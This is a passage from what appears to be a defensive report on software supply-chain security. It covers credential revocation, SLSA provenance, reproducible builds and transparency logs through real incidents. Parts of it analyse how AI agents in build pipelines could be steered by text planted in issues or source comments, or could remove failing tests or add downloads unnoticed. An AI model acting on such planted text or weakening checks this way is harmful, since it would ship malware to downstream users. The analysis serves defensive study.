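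The attacker used the owner's token to run workflows that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker tried to get a change to the release repository approved in the normal way, but failed, and then used the owner's token to override the protection and point the release workflow at a lookalike repository. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. LiteLLM normally requires approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes faster. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token anyway.

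If the release did use trusted publishing, every field in PyPI's rule would have matched, because the request came from the right workflow in the right repository. Trusted publishing replaces the stored PyPI token that failed in March, but it does not protect against someone who can rewrite the workflow.

The timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) puts the upload to PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. An outside researcher reported it at 12:06, LiteLLM became aware shortly before 13:00, and PyPI blocked the version at 13:23. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon logins.

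On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images (packages containing the program and everything it needs to run). In November it switched from a stored key to keyless signing, in which a workflow proves its identity and receives a short-lived signing certificate. This removes another secret from storage, but like trusted publishing, it assumes the workflow is secure, because an intruder who controls the workflow can also obtain its signature.

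### What a replacement list has to contain

After the March attack, CircleCI's *Reminder* told users of LiteLLM to replace every secret that had been present on an affected system. This is a good start, but each of those secrets may give access to a system that holds others. After a leak, the credentials to replace have to include any that someone holding the leaked one could read or get a system to issue, then any that could be obtained with those, and so on through any number of steps. In LiteLLM's case, the chain ran from the platform's master key to the owner's token, then to the secrets of its build pipelines, and from there to two engineers' accounts and several internal systems.

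Agents lengthen such chains, and they add some entries that an inventory of employees' passwords and servers' keys would probably miss:

- The key to the platform that runs the agents, because it opens whatever anyone has connected to the platform.
- Personal tokens that people have lent to an agent. LiteLLM's agents acted with the organisation owner's own token, so a review of machine accounts would not have found it. The list should name the agent as well as the person.
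- Keys to model providers, and anything in the agents' logs. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed an unrelated bug that could copy API keys in plain text into its spending logs and traces, where other staff could read them.
- Permissions that involve no secret. An npm package can have up to ten trusted publishing rules, and if an intruder adds one, it will go on working after the maintainers have replaced every token.

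Developers' computers also belong on the list. Bloom estimates in Adebayo's article that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. Any of them could carry a worm that searches for the maintainer's credentials, and often no person will have chosen the package.

The order of replacement also matters, as Aqua found. A new credential is safe only if the maintainers have first cancelled every old one that could give someone access to it. They have to shut the intruder out, cancel the old credentials, and only then issue new ones. Replacing credentials one system at a time is more convenient and keeps releases going, but it can expose the new credentials to the intruder.

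An entry on a list of credentials to replace is finished when someone has tried the old credential and the service has refused it. LiteLLM's master key was on such a list for months. In February 2026, Cline, which makes a coding assistant, believed it had dealt with an exposed npm token, but the token still worked.

LiteLLM eventually stopped relying on a list of tokens and revoked every token for every internal system and supplier, although Jensen and Wang believe that they traced every token the attacker could have reached. It also removed all members from its GitHub organisation except for one account that it was sure of. That halted releases for about two days. The company had lost track of one key in May, so revoking everything was probably the only way to be confident that no other key had survived.

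## Build provenance and what it records

A producer can protect every key and token and still ship malware if an intruder alters the program during the build. Such an attack makes the third premise false, that the build faithfully turned the recorded source into the product.

### SolarWinds and 3CX

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that many large organisations used to monitor their networks. In early 2020, intruders whom the US government links to Russian foreign intelligence installed malware on the company's build system. When a build of Orion started, the malware replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original afterwards. Anyone who read the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the altered build through its regular process and, from March 2020, distributed it as an ordinary update.

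SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the altered version. The intruders then broke into about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. The alarm came only in December, when the security company FireEye investigated an intrusion on its own network.

Something similar happened in March 2023 to 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses. It released Windows and Mac apps that contained malicious code but carried its valid signature, and Apple had notarized the Mac version. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, found that the intruders had reached the build systems for both versions. They had started from an employee's computer, which had a discontinued trading program from another company installed on it. Intruders had tampered with that program too, and it carried its maker's valid signature.

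The customers' signature checks worked correctly in both cases, but neither the customers nor the producers had evidence of how the signed file was built from the source code.

### Signed records of each step

One way to produce such evidence is in-toto, a framework that researchers led from New York University published in 2019. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps from source to product, the keys allowed to sign for each step, and the files that pass from one step to the next. Whoever performs step i then signs a record of it:

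L_i = Sign(k_i, (M_i, P_i))

Here k_i is the private key for step i, M_i lists the digests of the step's input files, and P_i lists the digests of its output files. A verifier checks that the layout allows k_i to sign for step i. It also checks that each file step i+1 takes from step i has the same digest in P_i and M_{i+1}. If someone replaces one of tidetable's source files between the download and the build, the two digests differ and the check fails.

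An attack like the one on SolarWinds, in which an intruder's program swaps a file during a build step and then restores it, is harder to detect. The standard in-toto tool lists the inputs before a step starts and the outputs after it ends, so the list of inputs would look right, and nobody knows in advance what digest the output should have. An in-toto record is therefore only as trustworthy as the machine that signed it. A layout can require several parties to perform the same step and get the same output, but that works only for reproducible builds.

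The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) specification sets out what a product's provenance records must contain, and how well the build platform must protect them, for the product to claim a given level. It recommends in-toto's format for the records.

### What changes between level 2 and level 3

SLSA's *Build* requires a provenance record at level 1, but the record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, so a recipient can detect changes made after the build. The platform must also have some control that stops its customers from tampering with the record, but the specification sets no minimum strength for that control.

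Level 3 is meant to stop tampering during the build. It adds four requirements:

- **Isolation.** One run must not be able to affect another, even within the same project. It must not alter the other's memory, leave anything behind for a later run, or plant false entries in a shared cache, a store of files that builds reuse to save time.
- **A signing secret out of reach.** The steps that the project writes must have no access to the secret that signs the provenance.
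- **Fields under the platform's control.** The platform must generate or verify every field itself, except the names and digests of the output files.
- **Complete parameters.** The record must list every setting through which an outside party can influence the build.

Removing the exception for output digests would gain little, because a build step could still fetch a finished file from somewhere else and submit it as the output. The platform would then truthfully record that the build had produced it. Even a level 3 record therefore shows which process produced a file, and only indirectly that the file came from the source.

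The specification describes an attacker who wants a malicious file to appear to come from a legitimate build. If a build with parameters P produces file X, and a build with parameters P′ produces file Y, the attacker wants a record that links P to Y. Level 3 makes it very difficult for a project's contributors, its maintainers or a thief with their passwords to forge such a record.

Signed provenance does not stop the people who run the build platform from forging records. Intruders who control the platform can also sign any record they like, and this matters for SolarWinds, which the SLSA specification uses as its example of an attack on the build process. The specification says there that higher SLSA levels make it harder to forge provenance and to persist on the platform, which is fair. Its more general claim that SLSA could have prevented many such attacks is too strong for SolarWinds.

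### The record and the check

For tidetable 2.4.1, a record in the format described by SLSA would contain roughly the following:

| Field | Contents | Use to the ferry company |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Name and digest of the archive | Must match the downloaded file |
| builder.id | GitHub's hosted runners | Must be a builder that the company trusts |
| buildType | The template for a GitHub Actions build | Explains how to read the parameters |
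| externalParameters | Repository, workflow file, branch or tag | Must match what the company expects |
| internalParameters | Settings chosen by the platform | No check needed |
| resolvedDependencies | The exact source commit, perhaps compilers and libraries | Optional check, as the list may be incomplete |
| metadata | Run number, start and finish times | Helps an investigation |
| byproducts | Pointers to logs | Helps an investigation |

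Before the check, the company lists the builders it accepts, the key each signs with, and the highest level it trusts each to reach. When the archive arrives, the company's software verifies the signature on the record, compares the digests and looks up the builder. If the builder isn't on the list, the software treats the record as level 1.

It then compares the builder, the repository, the build type and the external parameters with the values it expects for tidetable, and it should reject any parameter it doesn't recognise. The expected values can come from Marta and Joon or from the source repository. The company can also accept the first release it sees and check later ones for differences.

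Build provenance protects users only if someone checks it. SLSA recommends that the registry check each upload, since that protects everyone who downloads from it. But if an intruder takes over the registry, only a check outside the registry will help.

To keep the comparison simple, the specification also advises producers to keep build commands in a file in the source repository and record only the repository as a parameter. A list of commands changes too often for a recipient to check, while the repository's address stays the same from release to release. This approach has the same weakness as a trusted publishing rule. The comparison doesn't cover the file's contents, so the protection of the build settings depends on who can change the source.

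### TanStack

On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious package versions, two for each of 42 packages from TanStack, the JavaScript libraries through which OpenAI later lost credentials. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) rates the severity at 9.6 out of 10 and notes that nobody had modified the publishing workflow. The attackers used the workflow's own permission to publish. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports that they stole no npm token.

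The attackers exploited three weaknesses in TanStack's build pipeline. One workflow ran code from strangers' pull requests with the project's privileges. The release workflow relied on a cache that the first workflow could write to. Code from that cache, once it ran in the release job, could take the job's short-lived identity. The attackers used that identity to publish directly to npm, bypassing the workflow's publishing step.

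The malware collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and login keys from the machines that installed it, and used them to infect more packages. The SLSA project counted more than 170 infected packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. One victim was Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company, which received a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

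All 84 versions had cryptographically valid provenance. The records listed GitHub's hosted runner and TanStack's real repository, release workflow and main branch, so a recipient who compared these with the expected values would have accepted the malware.

Several reports said that the compromised packages carried valid level 3 provenance, which would mean that SLSA's highest build level had failed. The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the builder had never met level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2. A level 3 platform would have prevented one run from poisoning another's cache, isolated the build steps from the signing identity, and stopped the attackers' code from persisting into a later run. TanStack's builds had none of these protections.

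The project has an obvious interest in defending its standard, but its reply is correct, and anyone can check it against the published requirements. The mistake was easy to make, though, because a provenance record identifies the builder but doesn't state a level that the recipient can rely on. The recipient has to know what level that builder achieves. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, criticizes most teams for saying "SLSA" when they mean level 2.

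It's harder to say how much level 3 would have helped. SLSA claims level 3 would have blocked the route through the cache. It concedes that the workflow that ran strangers' code is outside the standard, and that attackers can use the same fault to steal publishing credentials. A thief could then upload a file with a weaker record or none. A level 3 record helps in that case only if the registry or the recipient refuses anything less.

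GitHub's existing path to level 3 requires a project to call a shared workflow that someone else maintains instead of writing its own. SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow.

### What SLSA concedes

SLSA concedes more broadly that provenance cannot show whether the producer intended to run the code that ran. Once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no rule applied to the resulting record can fix the problem. SLSA calls the TanStack records accurate, and each field was correct. But the records linked a legitimate build to a malicious file, so a user who read them as the file's history would have been misled.

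Both workflow runs that published the malware failed because the malware broke the project's tests. The provenance records didn't show this, since SLSA's format has no standard field for whether a run succeeded, and the usual verification tools don't check for it. According to SLSA, an alert for any release from a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes. Outside researchers noticed it after about 20 minutes, and InfoQ reports that TanStack admitted detection could have taken far longer if the tests had passed.

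TanStack also admitted to carelessness, since GitHub had warned for years about the kind of workflow that let the attackers in. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack removed the risky trigger, switched off its caches and pinned every workflow component to an exact version. On 26 June, GitHub blocked writes to the main branch's cache from the workflow runs that outsiders can most easily start, as trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* explains. That closes the direct route through the cache for every project on GitHub, but it doesn't bring an ordinary workflow up to level 3, because the build steps can still access the job's identity.

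### More malware with valid provenance

On 1 June, three weeks after the TanStack attack, an attacker compromised at least 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reports that the hijacked pipeline again produced valid SLSA records, and that Red Hat found none of its official products affected. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, says the attacker bypassed code review. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code generator for web applications, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

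The most instructive case is the September compromise of dforge-mcp, a server that connects AI assistants to other software. The malware was a loader that researchers named GHAPPIER. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK found that someone had used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September. CloudSEK suspects that malware on a developer's computer gave the intruder access, but couldn't confirm this.

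The account could already change the main branch. The intruder first edited the release workflow so that any change to that branch would trigger it. Fourteen minutes later, the intruder rewrote the workflow to publish without human involvement. The first malicious release was broken. The second worked and remained the newest version for almost 36 minutes. Its malicious code ran when someone started the server, not during installation.

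The record for that release is still in a public log, and it correctly identifies the intruder's commit as the source. As CloudSEK puts it, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." In the TanStack case, the stored source was clean but the file didn't come from it, a mismatch that level 3 is supposed to prevent. Here the file did come from the recorded source, so a perfect level 3 builder would have produced the same malware with an even more reliable record.

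CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes what can start a release workflow. In this case, the alert would have given the maintainer 14 minutes' warning before the workflow could publish. That is enough time for an automatic block, but probably not for a person who is asleep or away from their desk.

### When an agent wrote the change or the settings

Although none of these attacks needed an AI agent, an agent with write access to tidetable's repository has about the same power as the GHAPPIER intruder and would leave the same kind of record.

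Suppose the agent writes the leap-year correction, Marta merges it, and a fixed workflow builds the release. The provenance still ties the archive to a particular commit. It never showed who wrote the commit or whether the code was good, so it proves as much as it did before. If Marta read the change carefully, the ferry company is no worse off.

The SLSA specification defines source as material "directly authored or reviewed by persons" and treats it as the beginning of the supply chain, where tracing stops. Code that an agent wrote and merged without anyone reviewing it doesn't meet that definition. On a literal reading, that code would be the output of an earlier step whose inputs were the model, its instructions and whatever the agent had read. The specification doesn't state this conclusion, and the provenance record puts the commit at the start of the chain whether or not a person reviewed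 it.

If the agent can edit the build settings, the ferry company faces the problem that GHAPPIER exposed. The agent could add a step that downloads an extra component, or remove a test that keeps failing, and the company's comparison would still succeed. The only trace in the record would be a different commit, which every release has.

An agent weakens the provenance record most when it works inside the build job. SLSA defines build integrity partly by whether the platform followed the producer's build recipe. That question has a definite answer when the recipe is a script, but not when part of it is a prompt asking a model to get the build working, because many different archives would satisfy the prompt. The provenance also doesn't show which commands the agent chose.

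Level 3 doesn't rule this out. It requires the platform to block any outside influence that the build did not request, but when an agent calls a hosted model or opens a web page, that counts as a request by the build. The specification places no requirements on the build's own steps and expressly allows them to use remote services outside the platform's control. Files fetched during the build count as dependencies, but the list of dependencies may be incomplete even at level 3. A fully compliant record could therefore omit the model, the text the agent read and every command it ran.

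The format would let a producer list the model's version and the documents the agent read under resolvedDependencies, and put a digest of the agent's log under byproducts. An investigator could then work out what had happened, although the build still wouldn't be repeatable. The platform would have to collect this information itself, because a list that the agent compiles is only as reliable as the agent.

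### What the source track adds

SLSA version 1.2 added a second set of levels, which covers the history of the source code. According to SLSA's *Source*, level 1 requires only a version control system. At level 2, the hosting service must preserve the full history and issue signed evidence of who changed what and when. Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the project's own rules, such as requiring every change to pass the tests. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch.

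A recipient could demand this evidence along with the build provenance. Source Level 4 would have stopped the GHAPPIER intruder, who had one maintainer's account and would have needed two, provided that the account couldn't also turn off that requirement. It would not have stopped the TanStack or SolarWinds attacks, where the stored source was clean. The source levels and build levels cover different attacks, so a recipient who wants protection from both kinds has to check both sets of levels.

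The source track distinguishes people from automated accounts. It defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A trusted robot is automation the organisation has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts, and no one may be able to influence its identity or codebase unilaterally. Only trusted persons count towards the two people required at level 4. If an agent writes a change to tidetable, both Marta and Joon have to review it, whereas a change that Marta writes needs only Joon's review. Two agents that approve each other's work don't satisfy the rule.

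There is a large exception, however, because an organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot from a policy, for example by letting it merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. SLSA's examples are bots that copy code between repositories and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies. These bots do narrow, predictable jobs, but a tool like Dependabot can still bring in other people's malware. GitHub now makes Dependabot wait until a routine update has been out for at least three days, a delay that would have kept out the TanStack releases.

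It is unclear whether a pipeline agent could qualify for the exemption, because the source track doesn't mention AI agents. If Marta and Joon protected the agent's account and program code so that neither of them could change these alone, the agent would meet the letter of the definition. But a stranger could still influence what the agent does by writing an issue that it reads. The definition is evidently meant to cover only robots that no single person can steer. Protecting the code was enough to ensure this for a conventional bot, but for an agent, the definition would also need to cover what it reads.

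The ferry company may not be able to tell whether tidetable has used the exemption. The usual evidence is a signed summary that gives the highest source level a revision meets, and this summary doesn't have to list exempted robots. More detailed records exist at level 2 and above, but SLSA leaves their format to each hosting service, so one service might mark a change as the work of an agent while another might give only an account name.

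An account name is weak evidence of who made a change. The hosting service authenticates the account but can't detect who or what is using it. LiteLLM's agents worked with a token belonging to the organisation's owner, so their changes could have appeared under a trusted person's name. Attackers can also attribute their own changes to an agent. Strobes, a security company, found that the malicious commit prepared for the TanStack attack listed its author as "claude", with a matching email address. The attackers had made this up, which was easy because Git lets anyone enter any name in the author field.

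## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

Build provenance comes from the producer's own build system, so it gives little assurance to a recipient who suspects that system. Another way to test the third premise, that the build faithfully turned the recorded source into the product, is for someone outside the producer's organisation to repeat the build on their own computer and check whether they get the same file.

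Independent rebuilding works only if the build is reproducible. The Reproducible Builds project coordinates work on this across open-source software. Its *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts. The authors or distributors specify the artifacts, usually programs and packages but not logs, and which features of the environment matter, such as compiler versions.

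The producer publishes the artifact a = B(s, e, i), where B is the build, s the source, e the environment and i the instructions. The rebuilder runs the same build to get a′, then checks whether H(a′) = H(a), where H computes a digest, as in signing.

If a rebuild from source has the same digest as the released product, either the product came from that source or something corrupted both builds in the same way. If SolarWinds' Orion build was reproducible, a clean rebuild would have exposed the swapped source file, but Orion's customers didn't have the source to rebuild from. A rebuild of TanStack's packages would also have differed from the release. A rebuild of the GHAPPIER release would have matched, because the intruder put the malware in the source.

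### Why two honest builds differ

Builds of the same source differ most often because of timestamps. Many tools write the current time into their output, so Tuesday's build differs from Monday's. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk about the service that rebuilds packages for the Linux distribution Debian, lists "timestamps, timestamps, timestamps" first among the causes, followed by build paths. Other tools record the directory where the build ran or the name of the user who ran it. A tool that packs files in whatever order the disk lists them can produce two archives with the same contents but different bytes. Time zones, language settings and random numbers also cause differences.

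Developers can remove most of this variation by sorting the files and taking the date from the source instead of the clock. But a different compiler version can legitimately produce different code, so the producer has to record the version for the rebuilder to install the same one.

Debian's build machines write a file listing the environment they used for each package. The program rebuilderd takes a package from Debian's public archive, recreates the listed environment, builds the package again and compares the bytes. If they differ, a person can use the tool diffoscope to find out where. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that this can be difficult even when the cause is a harmless timestamp. A rebuilder that reports thousands of harmless differences will therefore probably miss a malicious one.

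### How much software reproduces

On 9 May 2026, Levsen reported that the service had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, the Debian release now in preparation. The figure was 98.3% for packages that run on any type of processor. In trixie, the current stable release, the two figures were 95.6% and 91.7%. The rate for trixie's PC security updates was lower, at 82.7%, though only 15 source packages caused the failures. That is still unfortunate, because people tend to install security updates quickly.

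These percentages are for packages that Debian ships, rebuilt in the recorded environment. Debian also has a stress test that varies the environment, and Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's PC packages as passing it. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) argues that the first measure is the one that matters to users, because it concerns the files they install.

Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced on 10 May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The software that admits packages to the next release now blocks new packages that fail the reproducibility check and existing packages that used to pass but now fail. Packages that have never passed can stay for now, and maintainers can ask for exceptions.

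F-Droid, a large distributor of open-source Android apps, already rebuilds apps when it publishes them. In a study that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in its July report, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had previously confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those came out identical, which is about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures, so a rebuilder should check a release soon after publication, while the components are still available. The study left out apps that had never passed, so it doesn't measure what share of F-Droid's whole catalogue is reproducible.

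Python packages do much worse. The July report also covers *No Snake Oil* (2026), in which Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI. They found that only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds from two automated tools, respectively, were identical to the published packages. The researchers then wrote a comparison tool that ignores differences they class as irrelevant. Among rebuilds that started from equivalent source, it established equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9%. However, a recipient who relies on this tool has to trust its rules for what counts as irrelevant, which a plain comparison of digests doesn't require.

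*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that a high percentage of reproducible packages protects users only if someone rebuilds the packages and an installer acts on the result. It found very few independent verifiers. Levsen counted five or six installations of rebuilderd for Debian and asked the audience to set up more, so that users would not have to put all their trust in one person. Debian also has a package, repro-threshold, which Debian (2026) describes as threshold-based reproducible builds for apt, its standard install tool.

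### Bitcoin Core's separate builders

Bitcoin Core is a widely used program for running the Bitcoin network, and a malicious release could steal its users' money. When the maintainers mark a new version, several people build it separately using Guix, a package manager that gives each of them the same compilers and libraries. Each person signs a list of digests of the files they built and publishes it in a shared repository. Bitcoin Magazine reports that anyone can take part, and that many of the regular builders don't write code for the project.

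The Windows and Mac versions need code signatures, which builders without the signing key cannot recreate. Bitcoin Core therefore splits the process into two stages:

1. The builders compile the program without code signatures and publish digests of the results.
2. The project creates the code signatures from those files and distributes them separately. Each builder attaches them to their own copy and publishes digests of the signed files.

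Reproducible builds make up for a weakness of hardware security modules, which cannot verify that a digest belongs to a legitimate program. When a build is reproducible, outsiders can compute the unsigned program's digest themselves and check that the signature matches it.

achow101 (2021) explains in *guix* that the project's verification tool can compare one builder's list with everyone else's, which makes a single mismatch easier to spot. A mismatch may have an innocent cause. In July 2025, willcl-ark proposed in *guix* a warning about a builder's local environment setting that could change the digests of the signed files.

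### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

All of Bitcoin Core's builders use the same compiler, because otherwise their results wouldn't match. If that compiler inserts a backdoor, every build will contain the same backdoor and the digests will still match.

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and added a backdoor to it, although the login program's source was clean. Anyone reading the compiler's own source could have noticed the code that did this, so Thompson made the compiler recognise that source too and insert both tricks into each new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source, and they would survive in every later compiler. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*,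 2015).

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, provided a good defence against the trusting-trust attack. Security researchers had assumed for many years that there was none. Suppose A is the suspect compiler and s is its source, so compiling s with A should reproduce A. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, from a different origin.

1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, X = T(s). X will usually have different bytes from A because T translates the source differently, but it should behave as the source specifies.
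2. Compile s with X to get Y = X(s).
3. Compare Y with A, byte for byte.

If A has not been tampered with, A and X implement the same source, so they produce the same output from the same input, and Y will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's tricks, Y will not contain them, because A was not used to make Y, and the comparison will fail.

T can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as they don't hide the tricks in A from this test. The test also requires the compiler to be deterministic, so it depends on the same work as reproducible builds. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, but someone still has to read the source.

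Some distributions are instead working to build everything from a program small enough for people to inspect. Guix starts from a 357-byte seed, which builds a slightly more capable program, and so on up to a modern compiler.

### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression program that many Linux distributions use to unpack source code. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to it and became a maintainer, partly by using other identities to pressure the existing one. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor. On affected systems, it would have let the holder of a particular key run commands remotely through SSH, the usual program for logging in to a server.

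Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on some test machines were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published the finding on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Few stable distributions had adopted the backdoored versions by then.

Most of the malicious code was in the public xz repository, disguised as compressed test files, which a compression program has good reason to include. The instructions that extracted it and added it to the program were only in the release archive, a bundle of source code that Jia Tan had prepared and signed. Many distributions built xz from that archive.

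Reproducibility did not help detect the xz backdoor. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) reports that xz was reproducible in all 17 sampled snapshots of NixOS packages from 2017 to 2023. But the published archive contained the malicious instructions, so any number of rebuilders starting from it in the targeted environment would have produced the same backdoor and confirmed each other's results.

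Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra instructions, but among a huge number of legitimate differences. The archive for a later, clean version of xz adds a generated configuration script of more than 26,000 lines and dozens of other files. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git*, an audit by a Debian developer on the blog Optimized by Otto, concluded that the backdoor was "not detectable with reasonable effort" by this kind of inspection.

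Malka proposes building the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the results. This excludes generated files that don't affect the program from the comparison. The two builds of a clean version of xz were identical. The two builds of the malicious version were also identical, because the backdoor activated only in builds for Debian-like and Fedora-like systems, and Malka was using NixOS. When Malka made the build resemble one of the targets, the results differed, and the backdoored library was 48 kilobytes larger.

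The method could have caught the xz backdoor, but only if someone had run it in an environment that the attacker was targeting, so each distribution would need to make the comparison using its own build process. If Jia Tan had also put the extraction instructions in the repository, both builds would have contained the backdoor. The method is useful because it forces an attacker to put everything where reviewers can see it, but the disguised test files were already there and reviewers hadn't recognised them.

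Projects can also make the archive itself reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository. PostgreSQL, a database system, does this. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) argues that reviewers could then spend their time on the actual source code. The drawback is that each project has to do the work, and a distribution can't do it for them.

Debian has begun checking an earlier step, whether its source archives match the ones the original projects published. In the mailing-list discussion *Include git commit id and git tree id in .changes files*, a developer wrote in January 2026 that about 8% of the original source archives in Debian's development version could not be shown to match. A new service called debaudit looks for such mismatches. This check is worthwhile, but xz would have passed it because the archive that Jia Tan published was already malicious.

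### When an agent takes part in the build

Rebuilding would catch one of the worst mistakes tidetable's agent could make, which is getting the wrong file signed. An outside rebuilder working from tidetable's source would get a different digest from the signed file's. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, already requires reproducible builds from projects that want an automated system to build and sign their releases.

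The agent can also make this check impossible, because outsiders can't repeat a build that depends partly on the agent's response to a prompt. Marta and Joon could let the agent work out a repair beforehand, save its commands as an ordinary script in the repository, and have a fixed workflow run the script. Outsiders could then repeat the build, but they would only be checking that the workflow followed the script, so Marta or Joon would still have to review the agent's commands.

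### Three rebuilders with a shared weakness

Suppose the ferry company accepts a tidetable release only if three outside rebuilders all confirm its digest. An attacker then has to compromise all three. If each is compromised independently with probability p = 0.01, the probability that all three are compromised is p³, or one in a million.

Now suppose there is also a probability c that a single cause compromises all of them together. For n rebuilders, the probability becomes

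c + (1 − c)pⁿ

With c = 0.001 and n = 3, this is about 0.001, a thousand times worse than before. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how little extra rebuilders help:

| Rebuilders | No shared cause | Shared cause with c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

The second rebuilder cuts the risk by a factor of ten. The third cuts it by less than a tenth, and the fourth makes almost no difference. The risk never falls below c, however many rebuilders the company adds.

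Two organisations that rebuild packages with the same software are less independent than they look, even if they use different machines. Debian, Arch and Fedora all have rebuilders that run rebuilderd, so a flaw in that program could affect all three distributions. But a shared tool also gets more attention and bug fixes, so it isn't necessarily a bad choice.

The same should be true of rebuilders whose recipes or machines are maintained by the same AI model. This is an inference from the formula, since the studies of Debian, F-Droid and PyPI didn't test it. Suppose three organisations rebuild tidetable, each with its own staff, computers and passwords, but all use agents based on the same model to fix their build recipes when something breaks. A misleading comment planted in tidetable's source could mislead all three agents in the same way. Even without an attacker, all three could make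 the same mistake, such as deciding that a real difference was harmless and adding a rule to ignore it. If models tend to make the same errors, c could be much larger than 0.001.

A similar problem could arise when people use models to look for backdoors. *Optimized by Otto* suggests giving an LLM a report of the differences between two versions and asking it to identify suspicious changes. An extra check helps, but if every distribution uses the same model, a change that gets past it once will probably get past it everywhere.

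The ferry company could reduce the risk further by having one of its three rebuilders not use the model. The shared cause would then compromise only two of them, and the attacker would have to compromise the third separately. The probability of all three being compromised would be cp + (1 − c)p³, or about 0.000011, roughly 90 times lower than if all three used the model. Adding a fourth rebuilder that used the same model would barely lower the probability.

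## Transparency logs and the detection of false releases

A rebuilder may discover that a released file doesn't match its source, but this helps the ferry company only if the warning arrives before the company installs the file. The fourth premise is that someone would notice a false release in time. The 2011 intrusion at DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, showed how badly detection can fail when the only record of what an authority has signed is on its own servers.

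### DigiNotar and the first public logs

*Black Tulip*, the final report of the investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the intruder's entry to 17 June 2011 and the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate for Google's sites, which attackers used for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The certificate came to light on 28 August, when someone posted it publicly.

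DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, but the intruder controlled the servers that were allowed to use it. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but couldn't tell whether there were more, because the logs were stored on the same servers and the intruder had tampered with them.

The incident helped motivate Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Certification authorities submit the certificates they issue to logs run by several independent organisations. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs. A forger can still get a false certificate, but can't use it against those browsers without first submitting it to logs that the website's owner can search.

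The programming language Go brought the idea to software in 2019. When a developer adds a component, Go's tools save its digest, and later downloads have to match. This check doesn't protect the first download, so the tools also look up the digest in a public log, the Go checksum database. Everyone who installs a given version should then get the same bytes. In Go's published design, users don't have to trust the log's server, because they and outside auditors can check its behaviour.

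Sigstore, a free signing service that became generally available in 2022, records each signature and the signer's identity in its log, Rekor. It also issues the short-lived certificates used in keyless signing, and npm and PyPI accept provenance signed this way.

### How the hash tree works

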